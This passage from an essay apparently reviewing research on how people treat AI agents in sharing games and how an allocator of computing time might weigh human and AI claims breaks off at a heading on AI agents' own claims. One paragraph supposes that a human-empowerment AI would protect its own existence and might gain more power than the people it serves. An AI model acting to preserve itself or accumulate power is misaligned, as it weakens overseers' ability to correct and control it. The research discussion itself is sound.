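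This weakly supports the idea that people give machines little because machines can't feel. Participants who thought a robot could feel emotions also tended to think it could plan, so the human-likeness score can't separate experience from agency. Earlier research that Dev and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, people gave more the more they thought the recipient could think and feel. In another, describing the robot NAO in human terms did not increase donations to it, but emphasising the tasks it could do made people more helpful.

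### Need

In the survey that von Schenk and colleagues summarise, people agreed far less that machines need or desire money than that humans do. Answers about machines also varied more (a standard deviation of 31, compared with 18 for humans), so some participants must have thought that machines do need or want money. A robot may need a new battery without desiring anything, but the question combined needing money with desiring it, so we can't tell which of the two people had in mind.

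Experiments suggest that a robot's needs affect how people treat it, separately from whether it seems able to feel. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, warning students that a robot might be scrapped made them more generous to it, although the warning gave no reason to think the robot could feel. People also preferred giving robots electricity to giving them money. However, both results come from hypothetical choices.

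People may also respond to a robot's need for the sake of its owners, who presumably want it to keep working. The NAO result fits this view, because participants helped more when they heard about useful things the robot could do. Researchers could test whether people care about the robot's need itself by giving the same warning about a robot that nobody uses.

The strongest evidence for this group of explanations is that naming a human beneficiary closed most of the gap in how people treated human and machine partners. This supports the broader claim that people share when they think someone will be better off. But because a person both needs money and can feel its loss, the result doesn't show whether need or feeling matters more.

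### Outsiders

If people treated AI agents as members of another group, they would probably favour humans even when this cost nothing. Zhuang and colleagues found no difference between human and AI partners in how strongly people favoured those who agreed with them. People who saw machines as a rival group might also pay to make them poorer, but few of von Schenk and colleagues' participants did so.

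Evidence from mixed groups supports the same conclusion. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Mutzner and colleagues, reports no evidence that labelling a group member as an AI changed what participants saw as the norms in their group. This is weak evidence against both the outsider explanation and the idea that the norm doesn't apply. However, participants couldn't shortchange the AI without also shortchanging people, so they had little reason to think about the AI in particular.

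The evidence that people treat AI agents differently because they see them as outsiders comes mainly from studies of bargaining in groups of three. But people in these studies offered supposed AIs less even when there was no human to favour instead, so they weren't only favouring other humans. They may have thought that an AI would accept less.

Some of the favouritism in online experiments may be toward other online workers rather than humans in general. Von Schenk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they cite research showing that workers on such sites favour one another. But participants shared no more with a machine that earned money for another participant than with one that earned it for its programmer, which suggests that this favouritism had little effect. Participants may also have thought the programmer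 deserved more for having done some work, though, which could have offset a preference for fellow workers.

### Expectations

Expecting bad behaviour can't explain the clearest cases of exploitation, in which Americans kept the money after the AI agent had already cooperated.

Expectations matter more when players have to guess what their partner will do, as in the coordination game that Dvorak and colleagues used. A drop in cooperation can therefore look like unfairness when players are only unsure how their partner will play.

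People may also expect AI agents to be coldly rational and not to mind being treated coldly in return. That expectation could be weakening. Niszczota and Antoniou think their results on social norms are consistent with people seeing both a thinking and an emotional side to machines' offers. However, they measured what people consider appropriate, and this view of machines' offers is only one possible explanation for the results.

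### A norm that covers only people

People might believe in sharing but think the norm applies only to humans. This would explain why replacing a human recipient with a robot mainly changes how many people give, rather than how much they give, and why some participants treat robots no differently from rocks. But the same pattern could arise if people give according to need, since neither robots nor rocks can spend money.

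The "computers are social actors" hypothesis provides a way to test this explanation. If people apply social norms to machines out of habit, they need to think before treating a machine differently. People who rely more on their first reaction should therefore treat humans and machines more alike.

De Melo, Gratch and Krueger (2021), in *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19*, reported this pattern early in the pandemic. Their 186 American participants each played twelve rounds of the dictator game, six with supposed humans and six with computers. In each round, they had 12 tickets for a $30 lottery and chose how many to give away. They also answered six questions that doctors use to screen for post-traumatic stress, rating how much the pandemic had caused them problems such as getting upset at reminders of it.

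| Impact of the pandemic | Offer to humans | Offer to computers |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 28% | 19% |
| Average | 44% | 38% |
| One standard deviation above average | 59% | 57% |

In the published regression lines, the gap shrinks from about 10 percentage points to less than 2 as the pandemic's impact increases. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to two things. Badly affected participants had more faith that technology would improve life, and they more often gave intuitive but wrong answers to puzzles. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

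The researchers say that intuitive thinking and faith in technology fully account for the effect, but their estimates don't support this. Accounting for all the factors they measured reduced the effect by 0.41 standard deviations, from 0.48 to 0.07. Intuitive thinking accounts for 0.12 of this reduction and faith in technology for 0.08, which together is less than half. Participants' scores on loyalty, authority and sanctity account for another 0.19, although this estimate was not statistically significant.

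Careless answers could also produce the whole pattern. Someone who clicked at random on the six questions, each scored from 1 to 5, would total about 18, above the threshold of 14 for a positive screen. Random clicks would also produce wrong answers to the puzzles and average offers of about half to both humans and computers. Almost two-thirds of participants screened positive, and the most affected offered strangers more than half of their tickets, while the paper says people typically give 10% to 25%.

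De Melo and colleagues checked this possibility by counting answers that were neither correct nor the tempting mistake. These answers did not significantly explain the effect. But three puzzles are a crude test of attention, and the most affected participants gave more of these answers. I would put little weight on this study until someone repeats it with better attention checks and randomly assigns people to decide quickly or slowly.

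### What remains when a person bears the loss

Most of the difference in how people treat AI agents and humans disappears when a person receives what the agent earns. But von Schenk and colleagues still found a gap of about six percentage points, and people also gave less to principals who had an AI agent acting for them. This suggests that people don't treat AI agents worse only because machines can't feel or don't need money.

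The belief that nobody gains when they share with a machine seems to explain about 70% of why Americans share less with machines than with people. Doubt about how the agent will behave is unlikely to explain the rest, because the recipient in a dictator game makes no decisions for the giver to predict. The rest could come from prejudice against machines, or the person who benefits may seem more distant when a machine is in between.

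Some people may think the norm covers only direct dealings between people, which could also explain the rest. Fewer participants disliked being ahead when a machine earned money for a person than when their partner was human. So a minority may drop the norm whenever a machine is involved, while most people keep it.

The balance may also vary by country. The lack of a beneficiary seems to matter less in Japan, unless participants there imagined one.

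### What the public believes about AI sentience

People might treat AI agents better if more of them come to believe that the agents can feel. The best record of these beliefs in the United States is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began in 2021. The survey defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that belief in AI minds and moral concern for AI both rose between late 2021 and 2023. By 2023, one in five adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the latest published survey wave, from November and December 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17% said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they do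 not, and 38% were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes. These results don't show that belief in existing AI sentience kept rising after 2023, although AI systems have changed a great deal since this survey.

People who believe an AI is sentient don't necessarily want to give it more. In 2021, 37% of respondents agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", as did 38% in 2023. The statement specifies that the AIs are sentient, so most of those who disagreed presumably thought sentience was not enough for legal rights. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. (The earlier paper gives 69% for 2023, probably because the survey asked about bans in more than one way.) People also felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Those who think an AI has a mind may worry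 about what it will do as well as what happens to it.

People also seem more willing to protect machines from harm than to give them other rights. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* summarises a study by Lima et al. that asked more than 1,400 people about eleven possible rights for AI. Respondents tended to oppose most of these rights, including the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. A person could therefore object to cruelty towards the database agent and still see nothing wrong with always putting it last.

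Online experiments may underestimate how much people care about AI. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, using the site's option for a representative sample. These participants had more experience with AI, but only 11% thought sentient AI exists, and they expressed less moral concern for AI. Differences such as age, politics and exposure to AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for it. Von Schenk and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues both used Prolific, so if stated concern affects behaviour, the general public might treat AI agents somewhat better than their participants did.

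### Would more human-like or sentient-seeming agents get more?

A rough calculation suggests that belief in AI sentience would have to become very common to change average behaviour much. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people made the non-selfish choice 29.9% of the time with a human partner and 9.4% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to nobody. Suppose that everyone who believes in AI sentience treated the machine like a human, and that everyone else behaved as if nobody gained. The overall rate of non-selfish choices would be 11.7% if 11% of people were believers, and 19.7% if 50% were. About 70% would have to be believers to match the rate of about 24% seen when people were told that a human would receive the machine's earnings.

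Even this probably overstates how well sentience explains the difference. Someone who thinks sentient AI exists may not think a particular program is sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also notes that people give even an AI system with experiences less extra moral consideration than one might expect.

A more human appearance seems unlikely to make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans when the two looked different, but not significantly less when they looked the same. People also shared less with machines than with humans, and this gap did not vary detectably between studies, though there were only nine. Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which human-like design had no significant effect on empathy toward machines. They expect people to remain less generous to AI agents even as the agents become more capable and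 personal, because the lower generosity may come from a judgment about what kind of thing the agent is. This is a forecast, since none of their studies used generative AI, but it is consistent with research they cite on emotional support. People felt supported by messages from a language model, but valued the support less once they learned it came from a model.

A likeable design could still lead people to give more to a machine in some settings, as the robot dog's popularity suggests. But such gifts may reflect the machine's appeal as a product more than what people think is fair. If the university wanted students to mind when the database agent lost its computing time, listing the people waiting for its results would probably help more than giving the agent a friendly face.

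## How can people be asked what is fair between humans and AI agents?

If the university trained its allocator to copy how people divide things with humans and AI agents, the allocator would learn people's self-interest and factual mistakes along with their values. Asking people what they think is fair avoids some of this, provided the questions separate people's values from their factual assumptions.

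### What an allocator would learn by imitation

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, participants who were ahead would pay about 54p to give a human partner £1, about 32p if a machine earned the money for a person, and at most 5p if the instructions named no human beneficiary. Suppose the allocator treats 54, 32 and 5 as the strengths of three parties' claims and divides tonight's eight hours in proportion. The doctoral student, who asks in person, would get about 4.7 hours. The lecturer, who sends an agent, would get about 2.8 hours, and the database agent, whose request doesn't mention anyone who needs its results, would get about 26 minutes.

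If someone then adds a line saying that students will use the database agent's results, its claim rises to 32 and its share to about 2.2 hours. The students needed the results all along, but the allocator had treated silence about them as a reason to give the agent almost nothing. The lecturer also gets much less than the student just for sending an agent. (The example probably exaggerates this loss, since people represented by an AI agent mostly did 5% to 20% worse in experiments.)

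Players' choices are especially poor to learn from when the players were told nothing about the machine's earnings. Many of them may have decided that nobody received the money because this suited them, and an allocator trained on their choices would act as if that were true.

The allocator would also learn selfishness, although it has no money of its own to keep. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested a small version of this kind of learning with students in Frankfurt. One member of each pair made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points, and a machine-learning program used those choices to make a 31st decision for the pair. The program looked for patterns in the payoffs and had no model of why people had chosen as they did. In the basic version, people took the option that was better for themselves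 about 70% of the time, so that was the main pattern for the program to find.

Klockmann and colleagues suggest giving machines explicit ethical rules or guidelines instead of simply aggregating people's choices, but someone would still have to find out which rules people accept.

### Separating moral weight from priority

In the earlier case, an AI agent has 4 units of a resource and a human has 9, and the allocator can give 5 more units to the agent or 6 more to the human. If the allocator chooses the human, we learn little about why, because they may give the agent low moral weight or may not prioritize whoever is worse off.

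Researchers can address this problem by asking the same question, with the same numbers, about two humans, two AI agents, and a human and an AI agent, then swapping the roles in the mixed pair. The table shows what people with six different views would choose, if those who give priority to the worse-off party use the square-root rule.

| Respondent's view | Two humans | Two AI agents | AI agent has 4, human has 9 | Human has 4, AI agent has 9 |
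|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains count fully, priority for the worse-off | Worse-off | Worse-off | AI agent | Human |
| AI gains count half, priority for the worse-off | Worse-off | Worse-off | Human | Human |
| AI gains count fully, no priority | Better-off | Better-off | Human | AI agent |
| AI gains count half, no priority | Better-off | Better-off | Human | Human |
| AI gains count fully, priority only among humans | Worse-off | Better-off | Human | AI agent |
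| Nothing can go well or badly for an AI agent | Worse-off | No preference | Human | Human |

Five of the six views favour the human when the AI agent is worse off, but each view produces a different set of four answers. The pair of AI agents is needed even though no human gains or loses there, because only that pair distinguishes people who discount an agent's gains from people who think it can't gain anything. Respondents also need a way to say that the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, someone who thinks agents can't gain may pick the worse-off agent out of habit and be mistaken for someone who discounts their gains.

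These answers show what kind of view a person holds. To measure the moral weight itself, researchers can vary the size of the human's benefit until the respondent switches. Suppose a respondent thinks that giving 5 units to the agent is exactly as good as giving 3.25 to the human. If k is the weight of the agent's gains, the square-root rule gives

k × (√9 − √4) = √12.25 − √9

The agent gains 1 and the human gains 0.5, so k = 0.5. Most people couldn't name such an exact point, but they could answer a list of questions that use whole numbers. Someone who would choose 5 units for the agent over 3 for the human, but 4 for the human over 5 for the agent, has a weight between 0.46 and 0.61.

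A question about two humans can test whether the square-root rule fits the respondent. If it does, giving 5 units to the human with 4 should seem as good as giving 7 to the human with 9, because √9 − √4 and √16 − √9 both equal 1. A respondent who gives no priority to the worse-off party would instead see 5 units to either human as equally good. If that respondent answered 3.25 for the mixed pair, the weight would be 0.65 (3.25 / 5). A researcher who skipped the question about two humans and assumed the square-root rule would report 0.5 both for this respondent and for one who follows the rule.

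Swapping the roles in the mixed pair provides another check. When the human has 4 units and the agent has 9, a respondent with square-root priority and a weight of 0.5 should think 5 more units for the human as good as 16 more for the agent. The respondent with no priority and a weight of 0.65 should think them as good as about 7.7 more for the agent. If someone's answers fit no combination of a priority rule and a weight, then no single number describes how much they think the agent counts. Someone who follows maximin would never switch in the question about two humans, however large the benefit to the better-off one, so this method can't estimate the weight they give the agent either.

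The calculation depends above all on the assumption that a unit does as much good for the AI agent as for the human. A respondent might instead think a unit does the agent only a quarter as much good, but care about that good as much as a human's. The agent then goes from the equivalent of 1 unit to 2.25, a gain of √2.25 − √1 = 0.5. This respondent would also be indifferent at 3.25, and would answer all four questions exactly like someone who thinks the units are equally useful to both but gives the agent a weight of 0.5. Researchers can't tell these two respondents apart by changing the parties, so they have to ask what a unit does for the agent.

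The comparison also requires that zero mean the same for both parties, and that respondents apply the same priority rule to humans and agents and believe nobody else gains or loses. Someone who answers all four questions may notice the comparison and try to look consistent. Researchers could randomize the question order and check whether people's first answers alone give the same result.

### Wording the question

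Researchers should state in every question who gains from each party's share, because respondents will otherwise guess. For an AI agent, they need one version in which particular people benefit, one in which nobody does, and one in which the agent itself can be better or worse off. Many respondents will not believe the last version. Asking them afterwards who they thought would gain would at least show which answers rest on an assumption that differs from the instructions.

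Computing time is a better resource to ask about than money, because an AI agent can use it directly. But an hour of it may finish the lecturer's conference plan and barely start the database agent's job. Describing both benefits as a fraction of the work each party needs to do would make them easier to compare, though not fully comparable, since finishing a job is not the same as being better off.

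The answer may also depend on whose decision people judge. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) had 1,002 US adults read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. All four would die in a crash unless someone diverted the train onto a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Each participant judged a repairman, a repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves.

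| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Fewer people approved of sacrificing one miner to save four when the description mentioned the engineers. Every robot has programmers, so the mention added almost no information, yet the share of participants who thought the robot should divert the train fell by about 10 percentage points. The clearest gap was 13 points, between the robot and the engineers. On the same question, the gap between the repairman and the engineers was 8 points and could be due to chance.

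One explanation Chen and Xie offer is that programming a robot turns a single tragic decision into a rule for all future cases. The same applies to the university's allocator, which will decide every night. People might answer differently if asked whether the database agent should come last tonight than if asked whether the university should program the allocator to put the agent last whenever a student is waiting. The second question is closer to what the designer needs to know.

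Deciding who dies is very different from allocating computing time. Chen and Xie cite a more relevant study, in which Kneer and Viehoff asked how humans and AI agents should allocate scarce resources. People were more likely to want an AI agent than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. Asking only what a human administrator should do could therefore underestimate how much fairness people expect from an AI allocator.

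People can also answer differently depending on whether they are asked what is allowed or what is best. In the mine train experiment, 89 people thought diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 thought it was permissible but should not happen. Together they made up 13% of the sample. Similarly, someone might think that the student should get the hours but that the database agent was treated unfairly. A survey with only a question about the best division would miss that second judgment.

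### Choosing judges, payments and samples

The most relevant people to ask are those who gain nothing from the decision, like the department's allocator. Weidinger and colleagues used a veil of ignorance to reduce self-interest, but this works poorly when the parties are a human and an AI agent, because no respondent expects to turn out to be the database agent. If respondents imagine being the agent's owner instead, they are judging what is fair to the owner rather than to the agent.

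Paying respondents for their choices also works differently when they have no stake. In a dictator game, payment means that generosity costs the player money, but an uninvolved judge has nothing to give up. Researchers can instead carry out one of the judge's decisions, for instance by running the chosen job on a real computer and leaving the other unfinished. This would improve on experiments with money, because a researcher can actually give computing time to an AI agent. When von Schenk and colleagues told participants that the machine kept its earnings, the money effectively went unpaid.

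Norm elicitation can show whether people expect others to share their judgment. In the dictator-game experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, roughly 40% of respondents gave their highest rating to the equal split, whether a person or a language model made it. But nearly twice as many gave their highest rating to handing over the entire £10 when the dictator was a model as when it was a person. This minority may think that a machine should not keep any of the money, even for its principal. Researchers should publish the whole distribution of answers, because the most common answer alone would hide this view.

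Written reasons can help explain such answers. All of Chen and Xie's participants explained their judgments in a sentence or two. A language model identified eight themes in 120 of the responses, and the researchers had all 1,002 coded by theme. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of explanations when people judged the robot, and in 12.4% when they judged the robot that engineers had programmed. Some of these participants didn't want a machine to make the decision at all, whether or not they objected to sacrificing one miner for four, which researchers can't learn from a yes-or-no answer. Chen and Xie treat this part of their analysis as tentative.

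Answers about the database agent could be just as ambiguous. "It can't do anything with the time" is a factual claim that the university could correct, while "students matter more" is a value judgment. People may also invent facts to justify a choice they have already made, so researchers could ask half the respondents about the facts before they choose and half afterwards.

Answers may also change as people get used to AI agents. Godazgar and colleagues studied ten rounds of bargaining that took at most 20 minutes, which is weak evidence of how someone will feel after relying on a personal agent for a year. Surveying the same people every year would show whether they change their minds. Adding new respondents each time would help separate real changes from the effects of having answered the questions before.

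The samples also need to be broader. Chen and Xie recruited only in the United States, as did Godazgar and colleagues. Niszczota and Antoniou recruited only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Americans exploited AI agents in the trust game much more often than Japanese participants did, so a moral weight measured in one country may not apply in another. Researchers should ask people in each country who they think benefits from the AI agent, because a difference in factual beliefs could be mistaken for a difference in values.

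### When people know they are training an AI

People may answer differently if they know an AI will learn from their choices. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with 213 people who responded to offers in the ultimatum game. Each participant saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from people and half from an AI. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, by about 0.36 standard deviations according to the reported test. The two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 equally often.

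In a second experiment, participants also rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI that only other people would encounter, so they could not have been seeking better offers for themselves later. The researchers concluded that people are willing to pay to make AI fairer.

Rejecting an offer cost participants very little, though. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and about 0.6 cents on average. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam beside every offer, which the control group didn't, so some of the difference between the groups may come from feeling watched.

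*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same pattern across five studies. People who had trained an AI also continued to respond differently in a later session, when they knew their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers describe this as a habit. A university therefore might not restore people's usual answers by announcing that the training was over.

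The participants' motives are less clear, and the researchers didn't ask about them. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, Kool says that participants may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

The Frankfurt experiment by Klockmann and colleagues suggests that people care less about what they teach an AI when generosity costs them more. All participants knew that the dictator's 30 choices would train the AI, but groups differed in who would feel the effects of the AI's decisions. The table shows how often dictators picked the selfish option, which never paid them less than the alternative. The last column covers only choices in which the dictator gained at the receiver's expense.

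| What the program's decisions affected | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| The current pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The current pair and a future pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Both pairs, and the dictator also earns half of what the future dictator gets | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Both pairs, and the dictator also earns half of what either the future dictator or the future receiver gets, with equal chances | 58.7% | 48.4% |
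| The current pair, with an even chance that the two swap payoffs | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Dictators didn't become detectably less selfish when they learned that their choices would also affect strangers in the future. Selfish choices fell from 73.0% to 58.7% only when the dictators themselves might end up with a future receiver's payoff. Self-interest can explain only part of this fall, because a dictator who cared only about money would still have picked the selfish option in 80% of rounds.

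The experiment had only about 30 dictators in each version, so it could have missed a modest effect. The standard errors are consistent with a fall of about 7 percentage points when a future pair was affected. The experiment also had no version without training, so it can't show whether training an AI changes people's choices.

The two research groups' results may be compatible, because people may want to teach AI systems to be fair but not want to pay much for it. Treiman and colleagues' participants could turn down an offer that annoyed them, and perhaps improve an AI's behaviour, for less than a cent on average. The Frankfurt dictators had more to lose, because a program that learned to be generous would also give away some of their own money in the 31st decision.

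Whether people read about the training also seems to affect their answers. Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people about AI training and get their consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied how this affects the data people provide, again using the ultimatum game. Most participants agreed to the training, but most didn't read how the AI would use their answers. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants read a detailed notice about as often as a brief one, and it changed their behaviour about as much.

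The researchers conclude that information changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But participants in the first experiment chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a university that trained its allocator on the choices of everyone who clicked "agree" would be combining two groups that behave differently, so it should at least record who read the notice.

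The number of people who supply the data may also matter. In another experiment, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When more people shared responsibility, they showed less concern for others, and the resulting models favoured selfish decisions. The researchers found that neither the incentives nor the effects on others explained this. A survey of ten thousand people would measure average opinion more precisely than a survey of a hundred, but each respondent might take less care over what the allocator learns.

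None of these experiments tested what people teach an AI about how to treat other AI agents. People who know they are training an allocator might give the database agent more time than they otherwise would, to set an example of fairness, or less, to make sure the system puts humans first. The university could test this by telling a random half of its respondents that their answers will train the allocator. Their answers may be closer to what people want the system to do, while the other half's answers would show what people choose when they aren't trying to influence it.

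Some people may also try to influence an allocator for their own benefit. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. An open questionnaire about the university's allocator would be similarly vulnerable, since staff who run many AI agents would benefit if their answers led it to give agents a large share. Inviting a random sample of people and counting one answer from each would make such manipulation harder.

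### When one person runs a hundred agents

Software is easy to copy, which creates a problem with no close equivalent among humans. Suppose the lecturer runs 100 AI agents and a colleague runs one. If the allocator gives every agent an equal share, the lecturer gets about 99% of the computing time, and the colleague gets less than five minutes of tonight's eight hours. If the allocator gives every principal an equal share, the lecturer and the colleague each get half, however many agents they run.

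Giving each agent a low moral weight doesn't solve the problem, because agents can be copied. If people counted an AI agent's gains at one-hundredth of a human's, a hundred copies would count as much as one human, and a thousand as much as ten. A survey could perfectly measure the weight people assign to a single agent and still give the wrong result once the agent's owner makes copies.

Priority for the worse-off can give people another reason to split their agents up. Under the square-root rule, giving 5 units to an agent that has 4 counts as a gain of 1. If its owner divides it into four agents with 1 unit each, and they share the same 5 units, each goes from 1 unit to 2.25, which counts as a gain of 0.5. The total gain is then 2, twice as much as before, although the owner has the same resources and wants the same amount. With 100 agents instead of one, the calculated gain would be ten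 times as large. Maximin has a similar weakness, because a new copy that starts with nothing becomes the worst-off party.

Counting principals removes the advantage of making copies, but a person could still register several organisations and have each one send an agent. It is also unclear whether the database agent, which works for the whole department, has one principal, dozens or none. And if AI agents could themselves be better or worse off, an allocator that counted only principals would ignore their interests. It would then matter whether a hundred copies of the same program are a hundred parties or one.

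The main experiments on AI delegates gave each principal a single agent, so they can't show what people count when they judge whether a division is fair. Researchers could describe two lecturers who need the same work done by the same deadline and vary only how many agents each uses. If respondents give more time to the lecturer with 100 agents, they are counting agents. If they keep the shares equal, they are probably counting principals or the amount of work. In another version, each of the 100 agents could work for a different student. Respondents who now gave the agents much more time would be counting the people who benefit.

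## Should a system that divides resources follow these judgments?

A careful survey could show what most people consider a fair division of tonight's computing time, but not whether they are right. Suppose 80% of respondents would give the lecturer less time just because an AI agent made the request. The lecturer could accept that figure and still object to the reason for the division. An allocator's designer therefore needs a view about what gives anyone a claim to resources before deciding how far the allocator should follow public judgment.

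There are three main views about who has a claim to resources. The first is that only humans do, and AI agents should get resources only as a means of helping humans. The second is that an agent has whatever claim its principal has. The third is that AI agents can have claims of their own if things can go well or badly for them.

### Only humans count

On the humans-only view, the database agent should get computing time only if that helps people. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective of this kind in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. An AI system would try to increase human power, meaning people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, and would not count the power of AI agents.

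The system first estimates how likely a person is to achieve each of many possible goals, with later success counting for less. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm, which gives the person's power in bits. (Other exponents above 1 are possible, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice.) Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve, so two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

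The system then combines the power of different people (I₁, I₂ and so on) into one score:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where ξ sets how strongly it protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each score 1. If one has 10 bits and the other has 1, their combined power is nearly three times as large, but the score is slightly lower, at 0.997. Making the more powerful person even more powerful would never bring it up to 1.

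A higher ξ gives more protection. If eight people can each choose between two outcomes and ξ = 3, taking away one person's choice lowers the score no matter how much power the other seven gain. With eight others instead of seven, a large enough gain could make up for the loss. The rule is therefore close to maximin, but the protection it gives is not absolute.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. One is that it must not matter which person has which amount of power. They expect a system that follows the formula to split resources equally between two people in most cases, but they leave testing to later work.

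One argument for counting only humans, and the worry behind the proposal, is that people could gradually lose power as AI systems make more decisions. Counting only humans also means that the designer doesn't have to decide whether software can feel anything, and that nobody can get a larger share just by copying an agent. AI agents could still receive a lot. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to protect its own existence, because people who rely on it would lose power without it, and it might even gain more power than the people it helps.

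But if AI agents can be harmed, this objective would permit any harm to them that didn't reduce human power. Heitzig and Potham leave AI agents out without arguing that they lack welfare, and acknowledge that it may be hard to decide who counts as human. A defender could reply that well-established claims shouldn't give way to speculative ones. That is a good reason to put the doctoral student's thesis ahead of the database agent, but not to ignore harm that could be avoided without loss to anyone.

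The proposal also doesn't suit the university's allocator well, because it deliberately leaves out what people want. The student needs six hours before a deadline, and it would be odd for the allocator to discard that information. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns people's goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones.

### An agent's claim is its principal's claim

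On the principal view, the lecturer's agent has the same claim the lecturer would have in person. This view also bases every claim on people, but the allocator has to work out whom an agent represents, rather than how each division would affect everyone's power.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests how this could work when many agents compete. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, it proposes giving every user the same amount of virtual currency, which the user's agents spend in auctions for computing power, data and other shared resources. The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

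Suppose the student needs six hours tonight, and the lecturer needs four by tomorrow night. Splitting tonight's eight hours equally would leave the student two hours short. In an auction, the student could spend heavily on tonight, and the lecturer could buy cheaper hours tomorrow. Both would get what they need, and neither would want to swap.

A lecturer with 100 agents would have no more currency than a colleague with one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique human, to stop people from inventing extra users. Some systems check a person's connections to others who are already verified, and at least one scans irises. A university could presumably rely on staff and student records.

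Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal currency, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of each hour. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, so the student who asks in person would need another way to take part.

These gaps matter because money can buy better agents as well as more of them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inequality in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. More agents can search for solutions in parallel, although the benefit shrinks if they are alike. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations with stronger ones. It also describes proposed remedies, such as a basic service for everyone or credentials that let agents deal only with others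 of similar ability.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have access to a good enough agent, even if some people have better ones. They also warn that capping agents' power could hold back innovation and that a single government provider could lock people in. In the university's case, a simpler remedy would be to have the allocator judge requests by the work they describe, so that an agent gains nothing by bargaining well.

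It is harder to decide how much the database agent should get, because it works for the whole department. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some agents will act for groups, and others independently in pursuit of social goals, but they don't settle how much such agents should get. People could pool their currency. If everyone starts with 100 credits and 40 students give the database agent 5 each, it has 200 to spend. But each student would benefit from its work even without contributing, so many might give nothing. The department would probably have to set aside a budget for it.

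On this view, an agent that works for nobody has no claim. The legal framework proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is similar. An agent set up to act on its own behalf couldn't be registered, and one that lost its principal would lose its authority to act once its credentials expired. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper compares it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. Treating an AI agent this way would make it answerable for harm without entitling it to a share of any resources.

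Their other example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, although the law doesn't describe it as conscious. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor and recognise a duty to care for it. A community could similarly decide that it owes something to an AI agent with no principal. The principal view can't explain such a duty unless the duty is really owed to the people who value the agent.

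### AI agents may have claims of their own

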